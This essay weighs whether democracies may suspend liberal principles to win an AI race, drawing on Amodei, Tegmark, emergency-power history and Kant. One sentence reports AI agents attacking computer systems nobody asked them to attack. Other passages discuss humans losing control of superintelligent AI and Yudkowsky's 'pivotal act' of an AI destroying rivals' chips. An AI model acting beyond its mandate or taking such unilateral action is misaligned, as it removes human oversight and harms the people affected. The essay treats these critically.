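Most of this requires no exception to liberal principles. Legislatures can debate and reverse alliances and export controls like any other policy. Amodei's rule would forbid some things that American law probably allows. He thinks the government could constitutionally record every conversation held in public, though it could do little with the recordings until AI could transcribe and analyse them all. A commentator in Lawfare objects that "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law. Filming everyone who walks up to the Pentagon's doors is legal, but targeting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants is not. Amodei's prohibition therefore needs a statute to define it, and he calls for legislation or even a constitutional amendment.

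A deeper problem with judging measures by whether they make a democracy resemble its enemies is that it is unclear which resemblances matter. Some are harmless, since democracies and autocracies both have armies and spies. A democracy could also put a small, secret office in charge of the most powerful AI without spying on its citizens or deceiving them, and the test would forbid this only if unaccountable power counted as a resemblance. It would be clearer to ask whether power remained answerable to citizens.

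Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells the technology, and in his January essay he defended supplying it to American intelligence and defence agencies. The export controls he favours also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and argues that Amodei should not be the one to decide how fast AI develops. His financial interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence for his premises, but it does not make them false. It also does not easily explain why he proposes compulsory testing and counts AI companies among the dangers.

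Amodei has changed his mind about slowing AI development. In January he called substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. He thought it was possible, at most, to deny them chips for a few years and use some of the resulting lead to proceed more carefully. By September, AI was speeding up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) therefore called for companies to slow down. As Bauschard explains, Amodei would let companies in democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects.

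Some people who accept the competition argument objected even to this. Leavy (2026) turned the argument against Amodei in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The argument sets no obvious limit on how much a country should sacrifice to stay ahead, so its supporters can always accuse one another of doing too little. Amodei does recognise one limit, saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He repeats that a pause is infeasible and undesirable and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also supports safety talks with China while keeping the export controls.

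### What winning would do to the winner

Katzke and Futerman accept the first premise for the sake of argument and assume that governments are rational and understand the stakes. They then argue that a race would defeat its own purpose.

Katzke and Futerman direct their argument about liberal democracy at the fifth premise. A system able to overpower China's armed forces could also overpower any opposition at home. The few people in charge of it, whether in a company, a government project or the security services, would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States, making a coup far more likely. Racing makes this worse because the developers would work fast, in secret and without consulting the public. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia if the United States remained liberal, but they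 doubt that it would.

A defender could point out that the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and remained a democracy. This is a real precedent, but AI might be able to watch and arrest citizens, which an atomic bomb cannot do. Amodei's answer to this danger is to pass the safeguards first. A court that could switch off a president's drone army would be a serious check, as long as the switch worked and the president could not replace the judges. Katzke and Futerman think a race may not leave enough time or openness to set up such checks.

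Their second argument is about whether people can control the technology, which the five premises assume. They don't estimate how likely people are to lose control of superintelligent AI, but if it could defeat the armies of great powers, losing control would be disastrous. A decisive advantage also requires sudden improvement, which would leave researchers very little time to adapt their safety methods.

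The third danger is war. A rival that believed the first premise would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before it was complete. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The project might stay hidden, but it would be enormous, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. The rival might hold back because it expected to win, but in a race that close the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. Defenders can reply that nuclear weapons would deter an all-out attack, but a rival facing permanent defeat might still gamble on a limited one.

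Someone can answer all three arguments by denying that AI will give anyone a sudden and decisive advantage. If the advantage comes gradually, losing control is less likely and rivals have less reason to attack. But other countries would then have time to catch up, so a democracy would have much less reason to set its principles aside to be first.

### Whether anyone can win

The physicist Max Tegmark thinks nobody would win an AI race. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either finishes. He puts AI in the second category because researchers are closer to building systems that match people at essentially all mental work than to controlling them.

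Tegmark proposes that each country keep developing "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for particular tasks, such as finding new drugs. Developers of more general systems would first have to give regulators a numerical guarantee of safety, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors do. He expects China to adopt similar standards because its government does not want to lose control either. The United States and China could then press the rest of the world to follow.

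Defenders of the race have two answers. One is that Tegmark is too pessimistic about control. Amodei believes that careful developers can build AI safely, and that if China won, less careful developers would build it instead. The other is that lasting tyranny may be the more likely disaster. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* guessed that Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 5% and 25%, but the chance of permanent authoritarianism, if nobody acts to prevent it, at between 50% and 75%. These figures are the commenter's, not Amodei's, but someone who accepted them could take Tegmark's warning seriously and still want to race.

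How bad defeat would be matters as much as how likely it is. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a system they are about to build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build the system. But if they think Chinese dominance less than half as bad as human extinction, and trust China to keep control of its system, they should hold back. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme view of this comparison. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

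Even leaders who care only about their own country might prefer an agreement. Many people who think a race is inevitable treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman consider it a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. On these figures, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

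The result depends heavily on the score for racing alone. Someone who expected the winner to be safe and remain liberal might raise it from 2 to 9, and would then want a better than even chance that the rival would hold back before holding back too. If the score is above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. People who disagree about what victory would be worth will therefore disagree about which game they are playing, so naming the game cannot settle their dispute.

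An agreement also requires each side to check on the other. In January, Amodei saw no way to enforce one. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian uses of AI, and inspections have worked for weapons that are similarly distinct from civilian technology. Their case is weaker if the project looks like a large commercial data centre. Inspectors can count buildings and chips fairly easily, but they would need access to the computers to know what the owners were training.

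### Good states, bad states and foreigners

Some critics reject the third premise. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues that a country should judge threats by how aggressive other states are, not how autocratic. China's government represses mainly its own people, whereas the United States has invaded or threatened many other countries. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei that China should be denied chips, but he too thinks the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. He adds that democracy may stop working by default if governments no longer need many people to fight, work or carry out orders.

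Defenders can answer that a country's record abroad does not settle how it would use overwhelming power. Voters can remove an aggressive president, and courts and newspapers can obstruct one, while the subjects of an autocracy have fewer ways to stop an aggressive ruler. Defenders can add that permanent repression inside China would be a terrible harm even if it never spread. But the answer about voters and courts holds only if elections and courts would still restrain whoever controlled the technology, so it relies on the fifth premise.

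The label also affects how the other side behaves. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, though it did not look at political leaders. Current Affairs describes a related problem, the security dilemma, in which one country arms to defend itself, its rival sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe.

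The argument already has a Chinese counterpart. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to take over his speciality within about a year, but feels he has "no choice" but to join the race, because other companies would carry on without him. He especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Waldron's question of whether the enemy may also invoke supreme emergency therefore applies here, and each side's exceptions would give the other better reason to fear it.

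Another objection concerns people outside the democracy. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was partly about surveillance of Americans. In the Tech Policy Press post *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans*, Irion objects that a limit on domestic surveillance alone makes everyone else a legitimate target. A French citizen has the same interest in a private life as an American, and France might well belong to Amodei's coalition. Irion also doubts that a contract could stop a military from misusing a model, and would rely only on limits built into the model.

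Defenders of weaker privacy protections for foreigners can say that a government has far more power over its own citizens, whom it can tax and imprison, and that spying on them endangers the elections that hold it to account. This is a good reason to treat domestic surveillance as especially dangerous, but it does not show that foreigners' privacy matters little. Governments also bomb and sanction foreigners, who cannot vote them out. A democracy could limit surveillance more strictly at home and still require a specific reason to watch someone abroad.

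### A worked example

We can combine the main disagreements in one calculation. For the race to end well, the democracy has to win it, keep control of what it has built and stay liberal afterwards:

chance of a good outcome = winning × keeping control × staying liberal

Each figure assumes success at the earlier stages. The figures below are invented.

| Policy | Winning | Keeping control | Staying liberal | Good outcome |
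|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.486 |
| Exceptions | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.392 |
| Exceptions, with liberal institutions that survive well | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.504 |

Exceptions make victory more likely, but haste makes it harder to keep control, and concentrated power weakens liberal institutions. In the second row, these losses outweigh the gain. In the third row, exceptions do slightly better because liberal institutions are as likely to survive as under restraint. If the chance of keeping control is 70%, exceptions are better only when the chance that liberal institutions survive is above about 87%, a demanding condition for a policy that begins by setting liberal principles aside.

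The calculation also counts defeat as zero, which favours exceptions because restraint leads to defeat twice as often. Defeat might be worth more than that, since the rival could lose its advantage after a few years or its government could become less repressive. If defeat were worth even a tenth as much as a good outcome, restraint would be better than exceptions in the third row too, by 0.526 to 0.524. If life under a foreign tyranny were instead scored below zero, a home-grown tyranny would also need a negative score, and exceptions make that outcome more likely in the second row.

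The democracy's chance of winning also depends on what its rival does. If the rival responds to the democracy's exceptions with a crash programme of its own, that chance might fall back from 0.8 to 0.6. The result in the third row would then be 0.378, well below the result for restraint.

None of the policies in the table includes an agreement with the rival. If an agreement held, neither side would have to win first, and with the other two figures at 0.9 the chance of a good outcome would be 0.81. Even if its collapse always meant defeat, an agreement with more than about a 62% chance of holding would be better than every policy in the table.

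## Who may declare an exception, and within what limits

Every figure in that calculation is an estimate, and the people who make such estimates are often the ones who would gain power from an exception. It therefore matters who has the authority to judge whether an exception is justified. Lawyers and philosophers have designed many arrangements for this, which differ most in who declares an emergency, who acts in it, who checks them and what happens afterwards.

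### From Rome to Weimar

When the Roman Republic was in danger, the Senate could ask the two consuls, who normally headed the government, to appoint a dictator. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (*The Emergency Constitution*, 2004) points out that a consul could not appoint himself. He would lose power to a dictator, so he had a reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator commanded the army and could put people to death, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. He served for at most six months, and nobody could renew his term. Rome had about ninety dictators in three centuries, and none stayed past his term.

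Sulla and Julius Caesar later took the title without the time limit, after winning civil wars with armies that were loyal to them personally. The rules could not restrain them because nobody else was strong enough to remove them from office. Ackerman doubts that modern democracies could copy the Roman design, because they choose experienced politicians to lead them and it would be odd to replace a leader like Churchill when the danger was greatest.

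The English philosopher John Locke let the ruler both declare the emergency and act in it. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he defined prerogative as "the Power of doing publick good without a Rule", and he allowed rulers to use it even against the law, because legislatures are slow and cannot foresee everything. For example, if a house is on fire, it may be right to pull down an innocent neighbour's house to stop the flames from spreading. If the people think the ruler has abused this power, they have no judge on earth to turn to and can only revolt.

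The legal scholar Oren Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, objects that Locke trusts rulers most when they are most tempted to override people's rights. Locke could answer that the fear of revolt restrains rulers, and England had just driven out James II. But that fear would restrain a government much less if the technology in dispute made revolt hopeless.

Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later joined the Nazi party, argued that law cannot govern emergencies. Laws are general rules for normal conditions. Nobody can list in advance every danger to a state or every measure it might need, so somebody must eventually decide that conditions are no longer normal. Schmitt wrote in 1922, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." If he was right, a liberal constitution binds the state only until the sovereign chooses to set it aside.

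Schmitt's premise is plausible, but his conclusion does not follow from it. A constitution that cannot define every emergency can still specify who must agree that one exists, and can require more than one party to agree. In Rome, neither the Senate nor a consul could create a dictator alone. Schmitt could reply that in a bad enough crisis the most powerful party will ignore the others. That sometimes happens, but it does not give anyone the right to do it.

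Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 left most of the decision to the president. Article 48 let him take whatever measures he thought necessary to restore public order. He could use the army and suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free speech and freedom of assembly. The parliament, the Reichstag, could cancel any of these measures by a majority vote, but the president could dissolve the Reichstag. In July 1930, it cancelled a budget that President Hindenburg had imposed by decree. Hindenburg dissolved it and imposed a similar budget, and in the election that followed the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. By 1932, emergency decrees outnumbered ordinary laws by more than ten to one. In February 1933, the day after a fire in the Reichstag building, Hindenburg signed a decree for Hitler's government that suspended all seven rights and stayed in force until 1945.

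Article 48 did not destroy the republic by itself. The first president, Friedrich Ebert, had used it to defend democracy against armed revolts. In July 1932, more than half of voters chose parties that wanted to end the republic. Johnson concludes in *Normalizing Emergencies* that constitutions collapse when a permissive law meets a leader who respects no unwritten limits. Johnson sees a warning in the emergencies President Trump declared on returning to office in 2025, because some, such as one over energy, concerned ordinary domestic policy.

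A check on emergency power does little if the person it restrains can dismiss the people who apply it. West Germany's later emergency rules forbid anyone to impair the work of the Constitutional Court, and they limit detention without a judge to four days. France's 1958 constitution, by contrast, lets the president decide whether an emergency exists and when it ends, though since 2008 the Constitutional Council must give a public opinion after sixty days. Charles de Gaulle used the power in 1961 against a military revolt in Algeria and kept it for months after the revolt had failed.

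The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter compared Rome with four modern democracies in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He concluded that a democracy must concentrate power to survive a great crisis, and set eleven conditions for doing so. Most importantly, the people who will hold the power may not decide when it begins or ends. They must have a legal basis for what they do, go no further than the crisis requires, make no permanent changes and answer for everything afterwards. Britain came close to meeting these conditions in the Second World War. Parliament gave Churchill's government almost unlimited control over people and property, but it could still dismiss him, and the voters did so in July 1945.

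Rossiter did not say who would enforce his conditions if the government ignored them. He also thought that in the atomic age emergency powers "may well become the rule and not the exception". If so, his design fails for the technology that worried him most, because it requires the dictatorship to end only when the crisis does, and this crisis would be permanent.

### Rising majorities

The attacks of 11 September 2001 revived the debate among American lawyers. Ackerman argued that terrorists might kill huge numbers of people but could not replace the government. He was more afraid that politicians would use each panic to pass permanent restrictions. He would therefore let the government detain suspects for a short time without the usual evidence, but make the emergency harder and harder to prolong:

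1. The executive may act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, or for two weeks at most if it is not.
2. A simple majority of the legislature may continue the emergency for two or three months.
3. Another two months require 60% of the votes.
4. The two months after that require 70%.
5. Every later extension of two months requires 80%.

After six or seven months, 21 members of a 100-seat chamber could end the emergency. Ackerman expects many legislators to vote for the emergency at first to show that they are tough on terrorism, then use that record as cover for voting against it. He thinks enough would vote against it to end it. In the 2001–2002 Congress, 115 of the 435 House members sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on 80% of the votes it tracked. Ackerman would also compensate innocent detainees and have judges protect them from mistreatment.

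Parts of this design already exist. In South Africa, a simple majority can extend an emergency once, and later extensions need a 60% majority. India adopted a two-thirds rule in 1978, after Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had used a 21-month emergency to imprison her opponents.

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, object that Ackerman leaves the government's powers vague. They argue that his scheme adds little if these powers stay within the existing constitution and is unconstitutional if they go beyond it. They also fear that judges would treat each emergency as having no bearing on ordinary law, although a country needs to remember how it once justified a great wrong, such as the internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War.

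In *This Is Not a War* (2004), Ackerman replied that the courts would not stop presidents from treating terrorism as a war. The Supreme Court had refused throughout the Vietnam War to decide whether that war was constitutional. A president who can only call an attack a crime or a war will probably call it a war, and a war on terrorism has no obvious end. Ackerman wanted to offer a third option that would be temporary.

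Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his remedy. If politicians benefit from panic, it is hard to see why they would pass a law to stop themselves. India provides a partial answer. The government that tightened the rules there had just won an election against Gandhi, who had jailed several of its leaders. Politicians who have suffered under emergency powers, or expect to be in opposition soon, have good reason to limit them.

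Ackerman's scheme is a poor fit for some technological dangers, because he designed it for a state that is certain to survive. It also assumes that the legislature can meet. Germany has a small joint committee that can take over if parliament cannot meet. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) notes that 35 American states adopted constitutional provisions, based on a Cold War model, for keeping government going after an attack. Legislatures have rarely used them, so no court has settled whether an AI attack would trigger them. If a danger lasted for years, the 80% majority that Ackerman requires would probably break down before the danger passed. But a legislature that has had years to consider a danger can pass an ordinary law about it.

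### Breaking the law openly

Gross thinks any attempt to write emergency powers into law will damage the law. He assumes that officials facing a catastrophe will do whatever they think necessary, and that constitutional arguments have seldom stopped them. If judges stretch the law to approve what officials did, it will stay stretched after the danger has passed.

He would therefore keep the prohibitions absolute. An official who believes that a disaster leaves no choice may break one, but must admit it publicly and accept the risk of punishment. The public then decides, through courts, elections or the legislature, whether to punish the official or ratify the act. This provides the authority that Walzer could not find to set the penalty for his politician with dirty hands. The victims may receive compensation even if the public forgives the official.

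In 1799, during hostilities with France, the American captain George Little seized a Danish ship sailing from a French port. President Adams had ordered such seizures, but Congress had authorised them only for ships sailing to French ports. The Supreme Court made Little pay damages, and Congress later reimbursed him. Andrew Jackson was fined $1,000 for defying a court order while he was defending New Orleans in 1815, and Congress took 29 years to repay him. Gross wants officials to be unsure whether they will receive such relief, because the uncertainty discourages them from breaking the law lightly.

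Ackerman objects that officials who treat lawlessness as a virtue may stir up more panic and go on to rule without law. *The Ethics of Emergency* quotes a similar warning from Machiavelli that once people get used to breaking laws for good purposes, others will break them for bad ones under the same pretext. Gross can reply that officials will break the law in a catastrophe whatever theorists say, and that admitting it is better than having judges call it legal.

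That reply depends on officials being honest. Thomas Jefferson, whom Gross uses as a model, believed he had exceeded the Constitution when he bought Louisiana from France, but said so in a private letter. The public also cannot ratify what it does not know about, so Gross's method suits the seizure of a ship much better than a secret surveillance programme. And punishing an official afterwards cannot undo an irreversible act.

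### Whether judges should defer

Dyzenhaus argues in *The Constitution of Law* that law must govern the whole response to an emergency. He uses "law" to mean principles that protect people from arbitrary power, so a statute that lets officials do as they like is not enough. Such a statute creates a "black hole", where no law applies. A "grey hole" has hearings or tribunals that look like legal protection but provide very little. Dyzenhaus thinks judges should try especially hard to avoid grey holes, because they allow a government to claim that it respects the law.

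Dyzenhaus thinks legislatures and governments share the duty with judges and should experiment with new institutions. Britain, for instance, set up a special tribunal with expertise in law, immigration and security to review the cases of foreigners detained as security risks. He regards the tribunal as a serious attempt, though the detention remained indefinite.

Dyzenhaus admits that the record of judges in emergencies is "at worst dismal, at best ambiguous". In 1942, a British regulation let a minister detain people whom he had "reasonable cause" to consider hostile. Britain's highest court decided that the minister's own opinion was enough, and only Lord Atkin dissented. South Africa's highest court drew on that reasoning in 1964, when it refused to order the police to give reading and writing materials to Albie Sachs, an opponent of apartheid whom they were holding without trial. Dyzenhaus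 believes the decision encouraged the security forces to think that they could torture prisoners with impunity. He takes comfort from judges like Atkin, who showed that the law gave their colleagues good grounds to decide differently, but their example is little reassurance that the next court will act on such grounds.

Adrian Vermeule argues in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) that Dyzenhaus's ideal is unattainable because black and grey holes are inevitable in American government. *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law* explains the claim: statutes excuse agencies from normal procedures in some cases, and judges interpret flexible terms such as "good cause" more generously in a crisis. Dyzenhaus can accept that some holes will always remain and still ask courts and legislatures to make them smaller.

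Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, defend judges who defer to the executive in an emergency, arguing that the executive has better information than a court, can keep it secret and can act faster. Critics say that frightened officials overreact and that emergency powers become permanent. Posner and Vermeule reply that fear can also make officials take a real danger seriously, and they doubt that wartime restrictions usually last.

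Posner and Vermeule's argument is weakest when the executive is not telling the truth. *Manufactured Emergencies* recommends that judges stop deferring when they have reason to believe that officials have invented or grossly exaggerated an emergency. An article in The Dispatch adds that words such as "invasion" and "emergency" mean nothing if a president can apply them to normal times. Posner and Vermeule could answer that judges will sometimes mistake a real danger for an exaggerated one. But stopping the executive does not always lead to disaster. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made President Truman return the steel mills he had seized to prevent a strike. The United States kept fighting the war during the strike that followed, which lasted more than seven weeks.

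Judges can most reasonably defer to a government's predictions when they depend on secret intelligence, and have little reason to defer on facts that anyone can check. Advanced AI complicates this because the companies that build it hold much of the relevant knowledge. A government that relies on those companies may know little more than a court could learn by hearing independent experts.

| Design | Who declares | Who acts | Who checks | What happens afterwards |
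|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | Senate and consuls | Dictator | Senate, through its control of money | Dictator leaves within six months |
| Locke | Ruler | Ruler | The people, by revolt | The people accept the act or rebel |
| Article 48 | President | President and ministers | Reichstag, which the president can dissolve | No fixed end |
| Rossiter | Anyone except the future holders of power | Strengthened executive | Legislature and voters | Full return to normal government |
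| Ackerman | Executive at first, then legislature | Executive | Legislative minority and judges | Compensation for innocent detainees |
| Gross | Nobody in advance | Official who risks punishment | Courts and public | Punishment or ratification |
| Dyzenhaus | Legislature or executive, under law | Executive | Judges and special tribunals | Ordinary legal liability |
| Posner and Vermeule | Executive | Executive | Mainly voters | Judges return to stricter review |

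Checks on emergency powers matter most when a technology might change who holds power. Control of money restrained a Roman dictator because he could not fight without it, and a vote restrains a president who needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. A government whose AI systems could replace those people would be much harder to restrain. A legislature that grants emergency powers over AI should therefore keep both the legal right to stop the systems and some practical means of doing so.

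### Rights that no emergency suspends

International treaties set limits that apply whichever design a country chooses. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights allow governments to derogate temporarily from some of their duties, but only in a public emergency that threatens "the life of the nation". A government may do only what the situation strictly requires, and may not break its other duties under international law. It must also tell the other members of the treaty, through an international official, what it has suspended and why. The Covenant also requires the government to proclaim the emergency officially, and prohibits measures that discriminate solely on the basis of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin.

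Under both treaties, governments may never suspend the right to life or the bans on torture, slavery and punishment for acts that were not crimes at the time, though the Convention makes an exception to the right to life for deaths from lawful acts of war. The Covenant also forbids suspending freedom of thought, conscience and religion, the right to be recognised as a person before the law, and the ban on jailing people for failing to fulfil a contract. Additional protocols to the Convention protect people from the death penalty and from a second trial for the same offence.

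The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lists only a few rights that governments may never suspend. In an emergency, they may suspend parts of the rights to liberty, privacy, free speech, assembly and free elections. Universal surveillance is therefore not automatically unlawful in an emergency, but a government would have to show that no milder measure would work. The UN committee that oversees the Covenant adds that a prisoner must always be able to ask a court whether the detention is lawful, because otherwise nobody could enforce the other protections.

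Outside review has sometimes been effective. Army officers who had seized power in Greece in 1967 claimed to face a communist threat. In 1969, the European Commission of Human Rights examined the evidence and found there had been no emergency. More often, international judges accept a government's claim about the danger and look more closely at its response. The European Court of Human Rights did this in 2009, when it agreed with the British judges who had ruled against detaining only foreigners.

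Relief can be slow even when a challenge succeeds. In 2004, the British judges cancelled the government's derogation, but they had no power to strike down the statute. The detainees were held for several more months before Parliament replaced it.

A government need not derogate every time it restricts a right, because many rights have built-in limits. In 2020, about ten European countries gave notice of derogations over the pandemic. Britain, France and Germany imposed severe restrictions without derogating, relying instead on the Convention's normal limits for protecting health. But declaring a derogation makes a government admit that it is doing something exceptional, which gives courts and citizens a clear claim to examine.

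### Emergency powers used for good

Derogation is temporary, and most designs for emergency government aim to restore the situation that existed before the emergency. In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos defend some measures that change society permanently. Governments already use crises to pass reforms that a deadlocked legislature would not, and Chachko and Linos want courts to have a suitable test for them. A permanent reform is by definition disproportionate to the aim of restoring the old situation, so they replace proportionality with two conditions. The measure must have broad support across parties and institutions, and it must not disproportionately burden vulnerable groups, even indirectly.

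Chachko and Linos apply the test to three American cases. President Bush's rescue of the car industry in 2008 passes, because the incoming president and the leaders of both parties supported it. President Biden's cancellation of student debt and President Trump's border wall both fail. Chachko and Linos also approve of European Union measures that nearly all 27 member governments accepted, including governments on the right.

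Schmidt and Kimbrell, who work for a libertarian foundation, reply that agreement in a crisis can be illusory, because frightened people support things they would normally oppose and critics keep quiet to avoid looking disloyal. The car rescue shows how easily a court could apply the test too loosely. The Senate had rejected a bill to save the carmakers, many Republicans opposed the rescue, and Bush used money that Congress had provided for financial institutions. They say legislation is already the constitutional way to measure consensus.

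Chachko and Linos answer that their rule on vulnerable groups and their requirement of an end date protect against agreement produced by fear. They also say that their test adds to existing legal limits rather than replacing them. But the critics are right about the car rescue, because the agreement of a few leaders is a poor substitute for a vote that went the other way. The test would work better as an extra condition on powers that a legislature has already granted. An end date also gives weak protection against permanent change. If a government used emergency powers to put all advanced AI under one agency, and the agency's competitors closed, they would not reappear when the order expired.

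### Whether a company may act alone

A company that builds a dangerous technology may come to believe that only it can prevent a disaster. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded one of the first research organisations concerned with AI risk, developed the idea of a "pivotal act". This is a single action that would greatly improve humanity's prospects, usually by preventing anyone else from building an AI that would kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that the first group able to direct a sufficiently powerful AI would need to use it for such an act, because less careful groups would soon build one too. His example was an AI that destroyed the specialised chips others could use to train rival systems. He meant the example to show how much power the task would require and did not propose it as a plan.

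The argument appeals to people who think a catastrophe is near and governments will not stop it. But the company would declare the emergency, act in it and judge the result, which even a Roman consul could not do. It could not rely on Gross's model either, because Gross's official submits to the public's judgement, and a company that had disarmed all its rivals might be too powerful for anyone to judge. Coady thought it absurd to let a huge corporation plead supreme emergency, and this company would claim authority over the whole world.

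The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), objects that merely planning such an act does harm. People inside the company would distrust one another over who would use so much power and how. Other companies and governments that suspected the plan would see it as a threat, and might hide their own work and race harder. The plan could therefore make a catastrophe more likely even if the company never carried it out.

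Critch also rejects the step from "somebody must stop dangerous AI projects" to "the company with the most powerful AI must stop them". He argues that developers can demonstrate the dangers and build tools for checking that others obey safety rules, which governments can then make and enforce. In a later essay, he contrasted pivotal acts with "pivotal processes", in which many institutions produce the same result over time.

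A defender of pivotal acts could reply that governments may ignore the demonstrations or respond too late. This is the most serious difficulty for Critch, who cannot guarantee that governments will act. But the company cannot guarantee that its AI will do what the company intends either, and a mistake on that scale might be impossible to correct. In 2023, Yudkowsky himself called on governments to shut down large AI training runs by international agreement.

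A company that fails to persuade a government can still stop its own work, publish its evidence and report a dangerous rival to the authorities. Locke's example of pulling down a house to stop a fire suggests it might sometimes do more. If a rival's system were about to cause a disaster and there were no time to reach anyone, breaking the law to disconnect that one system might be excusable. The company would have to admit what it had done and leave the courts able to punish it. The same excuse would not cover disabling every rival to prevent disasters that might happen later.

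## How openly the reasoning must be stated

Gross would let an official break the law in a catastrophe only if the official admits it afterwards. Many governments would rather admit less, or admit it much later. They may fear that an explanation would help an enemy or start a panic, or expect voters to reject the policy. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether any of these reasons can justify hiding the principle behind a policy, rather than just its details.

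### The case for openness

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if "their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. Kant's test therefore requires that a policy would still work if everybody knew the principle behind it, though nobody has to announce each action in advance.

Kant imagined a large state that wants to annex a small one lying between two parts of its territory. If the large state announced that it annexes any small state in its way, the small states would unite against it and the plan would fail. He reasoned the same way about countries that attack a neighbour merely because it has grown powerful. If they announced this policy, the neighbour would strike first, and they would have caused the attack they feared.

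The test has well-known counterexamples, several of which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005). Police cannot announce the date of a raid on the mafia, yet the raid is not unjust. A despot strong enough to crush any revolt can openly threaten to execute rebels. Kant accepted that the despot passes the test, because he thought it could show only that a policy is wrong, not that it is right. He also concluded that rebellion against a tyrant is always wrong, since rebels have to hide their principle, and many readers would count that conclusion as another counterexample.

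The police can pass Kant's publicity test by describing their policy more generally, because "We may raid suspected criminals without warning" works as a public principle. But an official can rescue almost any policy this way. "We may do whatever the nation's safety requires" would also pass, and Kant gave no rule for how general the description should be. The legal philosopher David Luban suggests that if publicity would defeat a plan, this should count against the plan only when the people who would defeat it have morally good reasons for doing so. Resistance from small states would therefore count against a plan to annex them, because they have good reasons to resist, but the mafia's efforts to escape arrest would not count against a raid. The revised test takes more judgement to apply, but it distinguishes between a government that hides a raid from criminals and one that hides a surveillance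 programme from the voters who would end it.

Rawls held that principles of justice must be public, meaning that everyone can know them and know that everyone else knows them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principles must not depend on anyone's ignorance, and they must be clear enough for people to tell what is required of them and check whether others comply. This condition applies to a society's basic rules, so it allows secret troop movements but not a secret rule about when citizens lose their rights. Rawls also thought that people who use political power should give reasons that all reasonable citizens could be expected to accept. A government could therefore defend an exception as necessary for its citizens' survival, but not by appealing to the hope that digital minds will one day fill the galaxy.

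The philosopher G.A. Cohen objected that justice can make demands nobody can state exactly. In the Second World War, people in Britain felt bound to "do their bit", though no one could have said how much that was. Rawls's defenders reply that vagueness matters less when the benefits are far greater than the sacrifice. This reply does not extend to a secret exception, even one with the enormous benefit of preventing a catastrophe, because the British public knew that there was a war and that the government was asking for sacrifices, and only the amount was vague.

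Openness may also improve decisions. Mill thought that officials who expect to explain themselves have to work out their defence before they act. But the evidence is mixed. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that central-bank advisers were less willing to disagree with one another when the bank published its minutes, and James Madison believed that meeting in private had let the framers of the American constitution change their minds. This is a good reason to let officials deliberate in private, but they should still give their reasons once they have decided.

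### Secret morality

The strongest argument for hiding principles comes from the English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). A rule against lying does good because most people keep it, though a particular lie might do more good than harm. If everyone learned that such lies were permissible, respect for the rule would fade and people would lie when they should not. Sidgwick concludes that an act may be "conceivably right to do, if it can be done with comparative secrecy", although it would be wrong to do it openly or recommend it to others.

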